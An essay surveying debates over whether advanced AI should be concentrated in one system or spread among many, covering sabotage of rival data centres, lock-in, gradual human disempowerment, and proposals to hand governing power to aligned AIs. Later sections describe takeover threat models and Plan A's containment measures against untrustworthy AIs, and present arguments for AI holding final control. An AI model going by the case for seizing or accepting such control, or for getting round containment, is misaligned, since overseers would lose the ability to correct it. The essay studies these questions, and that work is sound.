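Suppose that any AI model has a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If one model runs the whole economy, there is a 5% chance that everything fails at once. If ten models each run a tenth of the economy and their failures are independent, the average loss is the same, but the chance that half the economy or more fails in the same year is only about 1 in 16,000. The chance that at least one model fails, though, rises to about 40%.

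Using many models therefore replaces rare total failures with frequent partial ones. This is better if the working parts of society can rescue the rest, as they usually can when one bank or power station breaks down, but worse if any single failure could kill everybody, for example by releasing an engineered pandemic. Much of the disagreement between the two camps arises because supporters of a monopoly tend to imagine an act that nobody else could contain, while their opponents tend to imagine a breakdown that others could repair.

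More developers may also find more flaws. According to the post, one organisation would spend less than a whole industry on attacking its own systems to find weaknesses, so an AI could deceive it more easily. Users have often found problems in publicly released models that extensive internal testing missed. This is a good reason to let many outsiders examine a model, but they can do that even if only one company makes it.

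Supporters of centralisation can answer that one site is easier to guard than twenty, and that a thief will look for the most careless developer. Engineers can also divide a single system into isolated parts. The post's example is seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each component access only to the memory and functions it needs. Mathematical proofs show that the components stay isolated, so an intruder who breaks into one does not gain access to the others. A central AI project built on this principle would still have one owner but fewer single points of failure. However, nobody has shown how to divide a trained AI model this cleanly, and a flaw learned in training may be present in every copy.

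### Rivals who would rather attack than lose

The dangers described so far arise once somebody has a near-monopoly. Other arguments concern what other countries will do to prevent one. The lag-time model, in which a second AI can only defend itself, leaves this out. Real states already have spies, hackers and missiles, and one that has fallen behind can use them to attack the leader's project before it is finished.

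In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for the United States to race to superintelligence are also reasons to expect the race to end badly. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both beliefs are true, a rival has just as much reason to fear an American victory, and may go to war rather than be left helpless. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of its AI. If the project succeeds, it gives overwhelming power to the few people who run it, which threatens democracy in the winning country.

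They also dispute the usual comparison with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the race is a *trust dilemma*. In this game both sides like mutual restraint best, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Suppose that each side values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. The average values are then

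restraint: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

racing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q.

Restraint is the better choice whenever q, the probability that the rival also holds back, is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint would not be the better choice however high q was. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, ways to check that a rival is keeping its word could stop it without changing what either side wants.

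This argument works only if governments take the risks of winning seriously. A president who believes that engineers can control superintelligence, and that China would not dare to attack, may value racing alone at 5. Mutual restraint would then no longer be the preferred outcome, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is also weaker if superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, but so is the case for seeking a monopoly.

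*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because if the bid succeeded they would be at the winner's mercy, and if the winner lost control of its AI they might die along with everybody else. Rivals could begin by spying on the project, then covertly corrupt its training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Because large data centres are hard to hide or defend, each great power would know that its bid could fail, and so might not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

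The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas a decisive advance in AI may consist of a few new algorithms inside an ordinary-looking data centre. A government could miss an advance and attack too late, or attack over one that had not happened. Neither side may know how much progress the other will tolerate. Destroying a data centre might gain only months, and the owner might be a nuclear power that would retaliate. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly warns that, among states that can already destroy civilisation, the mere belief that one country is about to take over could prompt a first strike.

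Even if deterrence works, that is not an argument for spreading AI to everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with strict efforts to keep dangerous AI, and the chips that run it, away from terrorists and rogue states. Under their plan, a few great powers would restrain one another and keep everyone else out. A supporter of a single system can also reply that sabotage is a danger only while a monopoly is being built. Rivals would have little reason to attack a joint project to which they belonged, and once a monopoly was complete, nobody would be left who could attack it, which is what worries people who think about lasting mistakes.

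### Mistakes with nobody left to correct them

*Lock-in* means that a set of values or institutions becomes so secure that later generations cannot change it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list it separately from concentration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Either can occur without the other, since a ruler with total power might allow free elections next year, and a world of many countries might sign a treaty that nobody could ever amend. But concentration makes lock-in easier, because fewer people could object and there are fewer places where they could try something else.

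In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst kind of lock-in, a totalitarian state that never ends. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died because their successors did not share all of their predecessors' aims. Freer and richer countries abroad also undermined these regimes by showing subjects and officials that another way of life was possible and worked better.

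Caplan feared that technology and world government could remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance would expose dissidents, and longer-lived rulers would postpone struggles over succession. A world state would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or make it look bad by comparison. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and at 25% if it fell to one. Like Forethought's figures, these are one person's judgement, but few other estimates show so explicitly how much centralisation might add to the risk.

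AI could strengthen a regime in ways that Caplan only partly anticipated. A government might train AI officials and soldiers to keep the founder's aims after the founder's death, so that succession no longer changed the regime's course. Davidson and colleagues expect a ruler who could replace even loyal supporters to have an "unprecedentedly stable" grip on power. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, warns that AI could make states more stable and more totalitarian than any before them, even if the AI reliably did what its operators wanted.

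A kind ruler could lock in mistakes for as long as a cruel one could. Most past societies accepted some practice, such as slavery, that most people now consider monstrous, and change often began in places that its defenders did not control. A world under a single authority would have no such places unless the authority chose to protect them.

Defenders of centralisation argue that some lock-in is desirable, such as a permanent ban on weapons that could end humanity or a constitution that guaranteed free speech for ever. A central authority could fix a few rules and leave everything else open, provided that people could trust it to stop there. They also argue that competition can trap people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* admits that many independent actors may get stuck in an arrangement that harms all of them because whoever changed first would be at a disadvantage. An arms race, for example,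 can last for generations even though every country in it would rather stop.

Rivals who are trapped can sometimes negotiate a way out, since they would all gain from it. A locked-in tyranny is harder to escape this way, because its subjects want change but the ruler does not. This difference favours plurality, but only if the rivals survive long enough to reach an agreement.

### The positive case for many powers

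Some people want power spread widely because they expect good results, not merely because they fear the alternative. They usually appeal to history, arguing that many of the greatest catastrophes of the last century came from one person, government or group holding too much power, while plural societies proved resilient and did most for people's freedom and well-being. They add that printing, the internet and mobile phones all brought accidents and misuse, yet improved life overall. In their view, fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments, so anyone who wants to give up a system with such a good record should have to produce extremely strong evidence.

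Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the mechanism more fully in *Balance of Power* (2025). Because of economies of scale, an organisation with twice the resources of its rival may make more than twice the progress, so its lead grows each year. This growth used to be limited because large organisations were slow and hard to coordinate, and because their knowledge spread as employees changed jobs, competitors copied products and poorer countries learned from richer ones. Buterin thinks both limits are weakening, since automation lets a few people coordinate a huge enterprise and companies can now sell the use of a technology without letting buyers inspect or change it.

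Buterin's remedy is to spread knowledge and control faster. Governments can require common standards or ban non-compete agreements. Programmers can build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. Buterin also wants faster progress on defensive technology, so that a world with many powerful actors is less dangerous. In doing so, he concedes that spreading power is not enough by itself.

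Supporters of plurality also need some way for many actors to cooperate without a central authority. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could provide it. Today it is expensive to find a partner for a deal, negotiate the terms and enforce them. A personal AI could search constantly for good bargains and negotiate with other people's AIs. If the AIs could read each other's code, each could check in advance that the other would keep its promise, which human negotiators have never been able to do. The same technique might one day help states make agreements they now avoid for fear that the other side will cheat. But it would require people to be able to predict an AI's behaviour from its code, which they cannot do with today's models.

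One objection to the whole case is that variety is not always good. A greater variety of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would not make people feel safer, and countries that build their own AI will build it for their own purposes. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the historical record is also weak evidence, because all of it predates the technology that would devastate civilisation.

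A deeper difficulty is that plural societies worked under particular conditions. Hadshar observes that today's checks and balances were designed for much more even levels of capability, in a world that runs on human labour. Kings had to bargain with nobles and parliaments because they needed soldiers and taxes, and employers had to bargain with workers because a strike could close the factory. No faction was clever enough to predict and defeat every move the others made.

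This observation supports the warning about coups, because a monopolist with an AI workforce would be free of the restraints that held back earlier tyrants. But it also weakens the hope that a world with several AI powers would resemble the plural societies of the past. Five AI powers might balance each other while each was far stronger than its own citizens. Europe's monarchies, for example, kept one another in check for centuries while most of their subjects had no vote.

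### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses several simple models to examine how the number of people who shape the future affects the chance of achieving something close to the best possible outcome. It estimates that between 10,000 and 1 million people would be enough.

In one of them, a few people are what the article calls *bodhisattvas*, who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds and will devote most of their resources to it. A few others are *rivals*, who want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. Everyone else is easygoing. They want a pleasant life in this galaxy and care little about what happens far away, so distant resources are cheap and go to the bodhisattvas and rivals. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its potential value,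 or none if there are no bodhisattvas.

Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population, q the proportion of rivals and N the number of powerholders, chosen at random. The expected value is then

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The bracket is the chance that the powerholders include at least one person of either type. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the formula gives these results:

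| Powerholders | Expected share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

Adding people helps at first because each one might be a bodhisattva. Once there are enough people for both types to be present, adding more doesn't increase the value further. The number needed depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, which Forethought roughly estimates at between one person in four and one in a million.

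In a second model, which doesn't require unusually good people, everyone cares mainly about a private project and slightly about a good they all share. If each person values a unit of spending on the shared good m times as much as a unit spent on their private project, an agreement to pay for the shared good benefits everyone only when there are at least 1/m people. If m is one thousandth, that means at least a thousand people. Forethought guesses that m could be anywhere between one millionth and 1, which again gives a reason to add people up to about a million. The reasoning holds only if that many people can make and enforce a common agreement.

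Powerholders may also think better when there are several of them, because equals can safely disagree with each other, while a lone dictator's friends are likely to be flatterers. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. A larger group, up to about 10,000, may add people who hold rare but important moral ideas, or who will use AI to examine every moral view that anyone has proposed.

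As in the unilateralist's curse, the main drawback of a larger group is that it is more likely to include a *destroyer*, someone willing to ruin the future for everybody. If one person in a million is a destroyer, there is a 99% chance that a group of 10,000 contains none, but only a 37% chance for a group of a million. When Forethought adds destroyers to the bodhisattva model, extra powerholders improve the expected outcome up to about 10,000 and worsen it after that. Forethought gives this risk less weight than the benefits of a larger group because it thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could destroy so much without the others preventing it. Someone who thought such destruction was easy would choose a smaller group, which is close to the position of those who want very few dominant systems.

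The range depends heavily on guesses about how common each type of person is. Assuming that powerholders are a varied group also makes small juntas look better than they probably are. Forethought leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the chance that a seizure of power selects for bad people, and it suspects that the best number of powerholders is higher than its models indicate. Even so, the models offer more support for preventing rule by a handful of people than for spreading power to everyone. Rule by a million people, about one in eight thousand of those now alive, would score at least as well in these calculations as a worldwide democracy, as long as the million were a varied group.

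## The view that human agency matters more than the number of systems

Rule by a million varied people might produce a splendid future, but it would leave more than 99.9% of humanity with no say in it. Some writers would call that a failure however well things turned out. They ask whether people in general still decide what happens to them, and they think the number of dominant AI systems is a poor guide to the answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

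1. People in general should keep the power to shape their lives and institutions, and a future in which they lost it for good would be a bad one even if they survived.
2. They can lose this power under a single AI, which might rule by itself or obey a dictator.
3. They can also lose it under thousands of AIs, none of which dominates the others.
4. Therefore, the number of AI systems does not settle whether the future is a good one.

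The conclusion follows from the premises but is modest, since the number of systems could still greatly change the odds. The claim that agency matters *more* than the number of systems requires the further premise that the number has little effect on agency, or an effect too unpredictable to guide policy.

The claim about thousands of AIs needs the most explaining because it is harder to see how people could lose control to nobody in particular than to a dictator.

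### The economy, the state and culture

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people largely because all three need people to run them. Employers have to pay workers, governments need cooperative taxpayers and officials, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI could do the work people do in these systems better or more cheaply, the systems would no longer need people and would be under much less pressure to serve them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes the paper's description of people left "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

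In the economy, the process begins when a company replaces some of its staff with AI to save money, and its rivals have to follow or lose customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people with AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want before AI does any of it alone.

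Suppose that fully automated firms make up 5% of an economy and grow by 20% a year, while firms run by people grow by 2%. The automated firms would make up half the economy after about 18 years and 90% after about 32. No firm run by people would have to close. Together, these firms would be almost 90% larger than at the start, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 95% to 10%. This is *relative* disempowerment, in which people's share of influence falls even if they are better off. It becomes *absolute* when they can do less than before.

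The state could change in the same undramatic way. An agency might use AI to process benefit claims faster, then to draft regulations, then to decide which regulations to draft. Each step would remove some officials who could have objected to a bad order or listened to a complaint. Elections would continue, but the winners would have less and less influence over how the government worked.

*Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a cultural safeguard, which is that cultures have until now had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, singles out this point for praise. Once AI does the work, a culture could encourage people to live in isolation or have no children, and the economy would carry on without them. AI might also produce much of the culture, by writing songs and news and keeping people company.

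If people lost influence in one area, they would lose it faster in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes governments and the public more favourable to automation and so makes the companies even richer. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to protect workers. People who rely on AI for news and friendship may see little wrong with letting it govern. Today, people who lose out in one area can often use another to recover, as campaigners did when they pressed governments to limit factory hours. That remedy fails if people are losing influence over the government at the same time.

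*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values with which they govern everything else. As evidence, it cites social media algorithms, which it says have made politics more radical and shifted election results. Bales (2025), however, judges in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far, although better AI could change that. The economy is a more convincing starting point, since companies have an obvious reason to replace expensive workers and can do so without any change in people's values.

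The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios commonly assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Progress may be less smooth, because building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and investors who expect to be repaid. Mass unemployment could bring riots, bankruptcies or a government elected to close the data centres, any of which might halt the process while people still had the power to reverse it. Such scenarios are most plausible if most people stay comfortable enough not to resist.

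### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process that could leave even rich and powerful people without influence. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry more that the powerful will stay in control and stop caring about everyone else.

Drago and Laine begin by asking why powerful organisations care about ordinary people. Part of the answer is self-interest. Since the industrial revolution, states have grown richer and stronger by educating their people and keeping them healthy, and companies have needed skilled staff. If AI produced most of the wealth, a new data centre might bring a better return than a new school. They compare this with the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue neglect their citizens.

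A company might automate its workforce from the bottom up. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses "pyramid replacement", in which a firm first stops hiring juniors, then replaces their managers, and finally automates the people at the top. Unwritten know-how may slow this, because an AI cannot easily learn it from documents.

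Drago sees a more than 90% chance that AI will outperform people at most economically valuable work within 20 years. He expects society to be locked into the outcome one to five years after such AI becomes widely available. The second estimate is a guess, but if it is roughly right, voters might have only one election in which to respond. Drago and Laine want to spread AI to ordinary people and make institutions more democratic before then.

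The two accounts differ over who ends up with power, and some readers of Kulveit and colleagues think it is more likely to end up with a few people than with nobody. If so, the agency view and the case against centralisation concern much the same future, and counting controllers would be more useful than the agency view suggests. A single score for agency could hide who has power. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but point out that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A world in which everybody has a little influence could get the same score as one in which a thousand people have a lot.

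### Automated firms with no single culprit

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction even though no person or machine sets out to cause it. In one, companies automate their management as well as their labour. The automated companies buy materials, machines and electricity from one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it. People find the web too complicated to understand and too useful to shut down. It gradually uses up things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

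Critch calls the underlying pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is "agent-agnostic" because it does not much matter who carries out each part, and "robust" because it continues if one participant drops out. He gives wars and economies as examples. If one automated company decided to leave some farmland alone, a competitor would buy it. Replacing a ruthless manager with a kind one would therefore achieve little, and there is no single culprit to arrest.

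One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could join this web, produce as efficiently as any other company, and still use its profits for their benefit. It is unclear when such a company would start to harm its shareholders, who need water as much as anyone. The best answer is that companies can each serve their own owners faithfully and still, together, harm all of them. A factory's owners receive all of its profit but suffer only a small part of its pollution, so each factory may serve its owners well while the city's air becomes unbreathable.

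But owners who foresee this can agree on a limit, and good AI advisers would help them foresee it. The scenario therefore depends on both competition and a failure to make or enforce agreements. Who the owners are also matters, because shareholders might protect only themselves.

### Ball and Teslo on inevitability

Two essays from November 2026 bring the argument closer to AI developers. Dean Ball adapted *The Silent Consensus* (2026) from a lecture he gave at Harvard the month before. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, with an author's note separating his views from the company's.

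According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told an audience that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly runs companies and governments. He called this a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think the outcome is good. He rejected both the outcome and the idea that it is inevitable. In his view, the industry has no appealing picture of what human institutions should become.

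Ball set out more of the reasoning in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), also written in a personal capacity. Like Davidson and colleagues, he worries that automation could free rulers from needing many people's cooperation, and he concludes that people can be on the way to disempowerment even if they still vote. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights with no real power behind them. He proposes, among other principles, that any high-stakes AI action affecting bystanders' safety or property should be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation under human control.

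Ball is optimistic mainly because AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the consensus would have expected. He suggests that someone told five or ten years ago how capable AI is today would probably have predicted much more unemployment. This is a fair point against confident forecasts, but it is weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do nearly every job, which is when the accounts above expect the greatest losses. Ball acknowledges that he could be wrong. He thinks many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors.

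The writer Ruxandra Teslo is more concerned with people who would give up control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes moving to San Francisco and meeting an employee of a big AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many others in the city considered such a *handover* one of the better possible futures. She also overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better replaced humanity.

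Teslo objects that survival is too low a standard. After a handover, people would be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She asks what democracy would mean under this arrangement, how most of humanity could have consented to it, and how people without work would remain useful to one another. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. The case for handover rests on the hope that a sufficiently trustworthy AI would choose better than people do.

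Teslo's evidence is partly anecdotal, and she admits that people who build a technology may not be good at predicting its effect on society. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that the general public strongly opposes it. The estimate is rough, but even a much lower figure would matter if the supporters held senior positions at the leading developers.

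A handover also differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody has to propose it, which gives voters and legislatures a chance to refuse. Nobody gets that choice when disempowerment happens through a thousand separate decisions to automate a department.

### Whether the number still matters as a cause

Suppose people keep their agency in 30% of futures with many dominant systems and in 10% of futures with one. Someone who cared only about agency would then have a strong reason to prefer many systems. These figures are invented, and the real chance of keeping agency might be higher with a single system.

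They might do so because competition drives many of the losses described above. A company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind rivals that do not. A controller with no rivals could keep human judges, managers and legislators for as long as it liked. A lone friendly superintelligence could also let people run most of their own affairs, although they could not overrule it.

Dividing control of advanced AI among several actors protects people by giving them somewhere else to go. In the past, this protection worked partly because rival rulers wanted more workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines supplied the labour, military power and tax revenue, countries would have little reason to compete for migrants.

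A world with many powers today may also become one with few. Bales assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, then describes how unequal access to AI, autonomous armies and disinformation could concentrate power until a few states or companies held nearly all of it.

Ball also thinks the number of systems matters. He wants no actor or small group to be able to dominate the rest, but he does not want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would not be free either. He compares the arrangement he wants to a solar system, which has an order because moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. He takes the comparison from the American founders, who described government in the language of Newton's physics. His view gives policy a direction but does not specify how many AI developers there should be.

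The argument for making human agency the goal is therefore convincing. However, Kulveit, Critch and Ball all allow that the number of controllers could affect whether people achieve that goal, and they do not show that the effect is small.

### Taxes, votes and bargains

People who expect to lose their economic power could use the political power they still have to protect themselves. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use per token, the small unit of text that a model processes. The revenue could support people who no longer earn wages. The paper argues that legislatures should pass the tax early, because governments that already depend on AI revenue will have less incentive to look after citizens.

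This timing problem is serious because the tax itself would help create that kind of government. A monthly payment could make everybody comfortable, but recipients could not go on strike if the government reduced it. Giving each person shares in AI companies would be safer, because a government finds it harder to confiscate property than to cut a benefit.

Owning property may still not be enough to keep control. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed the history of the English elite in an interview with Wilbin. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose control without anyone taking their property by force. The outcome could be worse with advanced AI, because power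 might pass to machines, whereas in England it passed to other people.

Voting may protect people better than the intelligence curse implies. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. If everyone were in the same position, politicians would still need their votes. But pensioners now live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to retire themselves and who could resist a government that cancelled elections. Nobody knows whether the right to vote would survive for long if voters had no other power.

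A more optimistic reply is that owners and governments could ask AI what to do. If each AI reliably served its user, it could warn that a policy would eventually leave people powerless, and help negotiate a better one. This could prevent mistakes that people make because they do not foresee the consequences. It would be less useful when people foresee the consequences and continue anyway. Governments have had detailed warnings about climate change for decades, and some AI developers say that their own products could cause a disaster but that somebody else would build them if they stopped.

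All these remedies are easier to adopt now, while governments still need their citizens, than they would be later. They would also work better if countries adopted them together, because companies might leave a country that was the only one to tax or restrict AI.

### Rival to catastrophe, or a form of it

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, connects the loss of human control directly to catastrophic risk. In his model, AI causes a *polycrisis*, a set of harms that make one another worse. Harms such as cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation interact to do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Suppose a cyberattack alone would do 10 units of damage and a disinformation campaign 5. If the disinformation delayed repairs so much that the attack did 30, the total would be 35 instead of 15.

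Bales expects the harms to interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, and repeated emergencies could exhaust governments, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people might do nothing because private hospitals and gated communities would protect them, and disinformation could prevent the public from agreeing on what was wrong.

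This could lead to extreme concentration of power, or to what Bales calls *systemic control loss*. In the latter, groups hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. The AIs then compete on behalf of narrow interests, or pursue easily measured goals, such as a country's output, even when this harms things that matter more, such as people's well-being. People struggle to intervene because they have lost the necessary skills, cannot agree, or fear being the first to stop. Bales considers this a possible existential catastrophe even if no AI rebels and nobody dies, because it could permanently prevent humanity from reaching a much better future.

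Losing control could also make a violent takeover easier. AIs that already ran most of society would need less skill to seize the rest, and less desire for power to make the attempt worthwhile. A disorganised society would be slower to notice and resist. Even someone who cared only about preventing extinction would therefore have a reason to protect human agency.

Bales calls this route to catastrophe speculative and does not claim that any of it is likely. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, and aims only to show that the danger deserves more study. His argument is a reason to include lost agency when assessing catastrophic risk, but he does not estimate how much risk to add.

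Protecting agency and preventing disaster can still conflict. Ball wants people to keep their autonomy in using AI even when this sometimes means less security or economic growth, and someone who feared engineered pandemics most might reject that tradeoff. Bales's reasoning also differs from Teslo's. Bales thinks losing control could be catastrophic because AI-run societies might turn out badly for people, whereas Teslo objects even to a handover that turns out well.

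## The view that a trustworthy AI should be given control

Some people would welcome the kind of handover Teslo rejects. They care more about how well people's lives go than about keeping people in charge. If an AI could govern more wisely and kindly than people do, they see no good reason to keep it out of government.

### Government as a service

The blogger Scott Alexander defended this view in *Against Against Handover*, an essay from October 2026. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to confuse. *Successionism* is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if it overrides human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. *Handoverism* puts human interests first, but holds that people may serve those interests best by giving control to aligned AIs, whose goals fit those interests. Alexander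 finds handoverism plausible.

This view treats the state as a service provider. People need somebody to keep the peace, settle disputes and prevent disasters, and they should choose whoever does it best. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios report on the AI industry, supporters compare handing control to an AI with switching to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, if an AI had proved better than any person at preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control might be irrational or even unethical.

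Trusting an AI to govern differs from trusting one to drive a car. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and engineers can compare crash rates because everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Much of politics is disagreement about goals, such as how much the young should pay to support the old, and no safety record can settle that. People also couldn't leave an AI that governed the whole world, as customers can leave a bad service provider. The case for giving an AI control is therefore most persuasive for tasks whose purpose almost nobody disputes, such as preventing nuclear war.

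### From guardian to god

Alexander describes five possible arrangements: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. An illustration in Parekh's article places them in that order on a slider that starts from human control today.

The name "Kemalist AI" refers to Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Kemal Atatürk. The army usually let politicians govern, but it removed several governments it thought had betrayed the republic's principles. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave everyday politics to people and step in only to protect the constitution. "President Claude", after Anthropic's AI model, suggests one AI at the head of the executive, while a "Parliament of Angels" suggests many benevolent AIs deciding together. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud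 and does little else. The last arrangement has no such limits. As Teslo quotes him, Alexander thinks people could tell a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once they had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

An AI president would be one system, an AI parliament would be many, and an AI guardian could be either. In every case, AI would take over at least some decisions that people make today. How much control people give up depends less on the number of AIs than on which decisions they make and whether anyone can overrule them. People might be able to vote an AI president out of office. An AI night watchman would make far fewer decisions, but if it could defeat every army, people could never overrule those decisions.

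### Plan A

Teslo thinks the most concrete account of a handover is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported that the group now proposed delaying superintelligence so that the world would be ready for it. The main scenario in *AI 2040*, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

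Alexander wrote some of Plan A and explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as its writers think they would, including by working against the United States when that benefits them. The plan centers on a system in which two countries jointly regulate AI, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares to an arms control deal. Since neither country trusts the other, the system has to work even if both try to cheat.

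The two governments first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They then find the existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. This would locate an estimated 98.5% of them, according to the paper. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, but according to the paper, engineers could have it ready in one to two years.

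From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AIs in these data centres, under a limit that both countries raise at the same rate. Everyone in the world can use the results. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause once AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and set billions of copies to work on alignment and other problems.

The plan includes safeguards in case these AIs are not trustworthy. The data centres' connections to the outside world are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers also create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under tight security, to learn what they would do. Alexander concedes that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan postpones building one.

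Under the plan, people hand the *sovereignty layer* of government to AIs around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, and keep the *policy layer* themselves. This role for AI resembles the Kemalist guardian more than the god. An American president or Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup.

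This arrangement may be temporary, however. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the handover and helps to plan humanity's future in space, in consultation with human governments. Alexander says the AIs should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe. In a reply to readers of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors writes that by this point "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". If so, the policy layer would gradually shrink as well, and human governments might approve plans they could not have made or properly checked.

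In the Plan A scenario, rival companies in several countries build many AIs. Each country may give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose them. The AIs then settle conflicts by bargaining with each other in ways that people cannot follow. Plan A is therefore multipolar if we count AI systems, but it still ends with AIs having the final say over the world's most important weapons.

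### How long a pause could last

If two governments could control AI this well, they might continue to do so and never hand over control. The authors reject this because they expect the system to break down. Alexander notes that the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A country might also hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and use them to train a military AI. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the pause has to achieve its purpose before then. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving until a dangerous AI no longer needs a giant data centre.

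One reader objected that somebody might soon find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should therefore restrict the spread of research. Plan A's defenders replied that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow progress in algorithms, and that forbidding researchers to talk to each other would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments had such an algorithm, each could run a superintelligence without the other knowing.

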